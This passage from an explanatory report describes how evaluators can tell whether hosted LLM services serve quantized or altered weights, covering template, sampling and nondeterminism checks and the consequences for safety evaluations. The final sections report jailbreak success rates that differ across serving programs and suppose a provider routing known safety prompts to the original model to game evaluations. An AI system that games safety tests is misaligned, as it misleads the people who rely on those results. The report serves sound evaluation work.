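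The low schema accuracy of several other services probably has little to do with precision. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce the official results with the released weights. At first, only 218 tool calls succeeded. vLLM had left out the marker that starts the model's reply and turned empty messages into stray text, and its parser had rejected tool calls with slightly unusual identifiers.

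Fixing the prompt errors raised the number of successful calls to about 1,000 and $F_1$ to 83.6%, as close to the official service as that service is to itself. Most of the remaining 318 errors seem to have occurred because vLLM, unlike Moonshot AI's service, had no safeguard to stop the model from calling tools that the request didn't offer. Together AI's 72% is close to what the plain open-source programs achieved, so it isn't evidence of quantization. Conversely, such a safeguard could give a badly quantized model perfect schema accuracy.

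Moonshot AI later replaced the test with a broader one, released with Kimi K2.6. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the earlier anomalies to wrong sampling settings, so the new version checks these settings first. It then tests image input, tool calls, coding and long mathematical answers, which can expose quantization damage that short tests miss. The full test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot AI also works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang to fix faults and gives providers early access to new models.

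The reference itself may have 4-bit weights, as with Kimi K3. Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking also have 4-bit weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*.

### Separating quantization from other causes

Wu and colleagues point out that an evaluator can't prove from text alone which part of a service differs from the reference. The evaluator can still rule out several causes one at a time.

| Possible cause | Useful check |
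|---|---|
| Chat template | Compare the number of prompt tokens reported by the service with the local count |
| Sampling settings | Fit the temperature to the replies, or test whether the service obeys the requested settings |
| Software fault | Run the released weights in the same serving program |
| Numerical nondeterminism | Compare the reference with itself on different hardware and in different programs |
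| Quantization | Compare the service with local copies at several precisions |

The chat template is the text a program adds around each message to mark who is speaking. Gao and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.1 added the current date, but the services' token counts matched the older Llama 3 template. They switched their local copy to the older template because the test might otherwise have flagged correctly served models.

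One missing character can distort a test's result. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test flagged one Mistral 7B service every time because the service removed the space at the start of each reply. After they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. Their own test, which doesn't compare text character by character, flagged the service only 19% of the time before they restored the space.

Numerical nondeterminism is harder to remove. Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), citing Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a service may change this order when it processes different numbers of requests together. The same prompt can then give different replies even when the program always picks the most probable token.

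This variation is the baseline for judging any drift. When Zhu and colleagues compared the same models on two types of GPU, their test detected a difference in 6% to 9% of trials, close to the 5% expected by chance. Differences between serving programs can be larger. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the MMD between two deployments of the same model can be quite large even at a reputable provider, and concluded that such tests can't be fully trusted.

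After these checks, the evaluator can see which local version the service most resembles. Gao and colleagues grouped services and local versions by their MMDs, and the services that had passed usually fell into the same group as the 32-bit and 16-bit versions. A close match to a 4-bit copy would be good evidence of quantization, but a provider may use a format that the evaluator hasn't tried.

Checking precision is much easier when the provider cooperates. In *DiFR* (2025), the verifier knows the claimed precision, the sampling settings and the random seed, and checks each token against a trusted run of the model. Because the seed fixes the random choices, sampling no longer hides small differences between the served model and the trusted one.

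### What this means for safety evaluations

A safety result applies to the version and service that produced it. A developer may test the original model and ship a 4-bit copy, the case Kaya studied. Conversely, an evaluator may test an open model through a service and attribute the result to the released weights.

The serving program can also change a model's behaviour, so a comparison needs to match the program as well as the precision. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran identical weights in six serving programs. For a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model, the success rate of jailbreak prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs, which is comparable to some of the shifts that quantization caused in other models. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks in every program.

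A general equality test is a weak substitute for testing safety on the service itself. Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia prompts (flagged in 4% of trials) but failed on coding prompts (100%) and ordinary chat requests (90%). A service could likewise match the reference on everyday text and differ on harmful requests. The evaluator should run the equality test on the safety prompts, or repeat the safety evaluation on the service.

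A repeated test needs enough prompts to detect the change that matters. Two hundred prompts per version are enough to detect a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 80%, but detecting a fall to 88% takes about 3,800. If the prompts are known, a dishonest provider could recognise them and send only those requests to the original model.

The evaluator should report the provider, the date, the stated precision and the sampling settings with the result. Providers can change the precision or the sampling settings without notice, so an evaluation from several months ago may describe a version that the service no longer runs.
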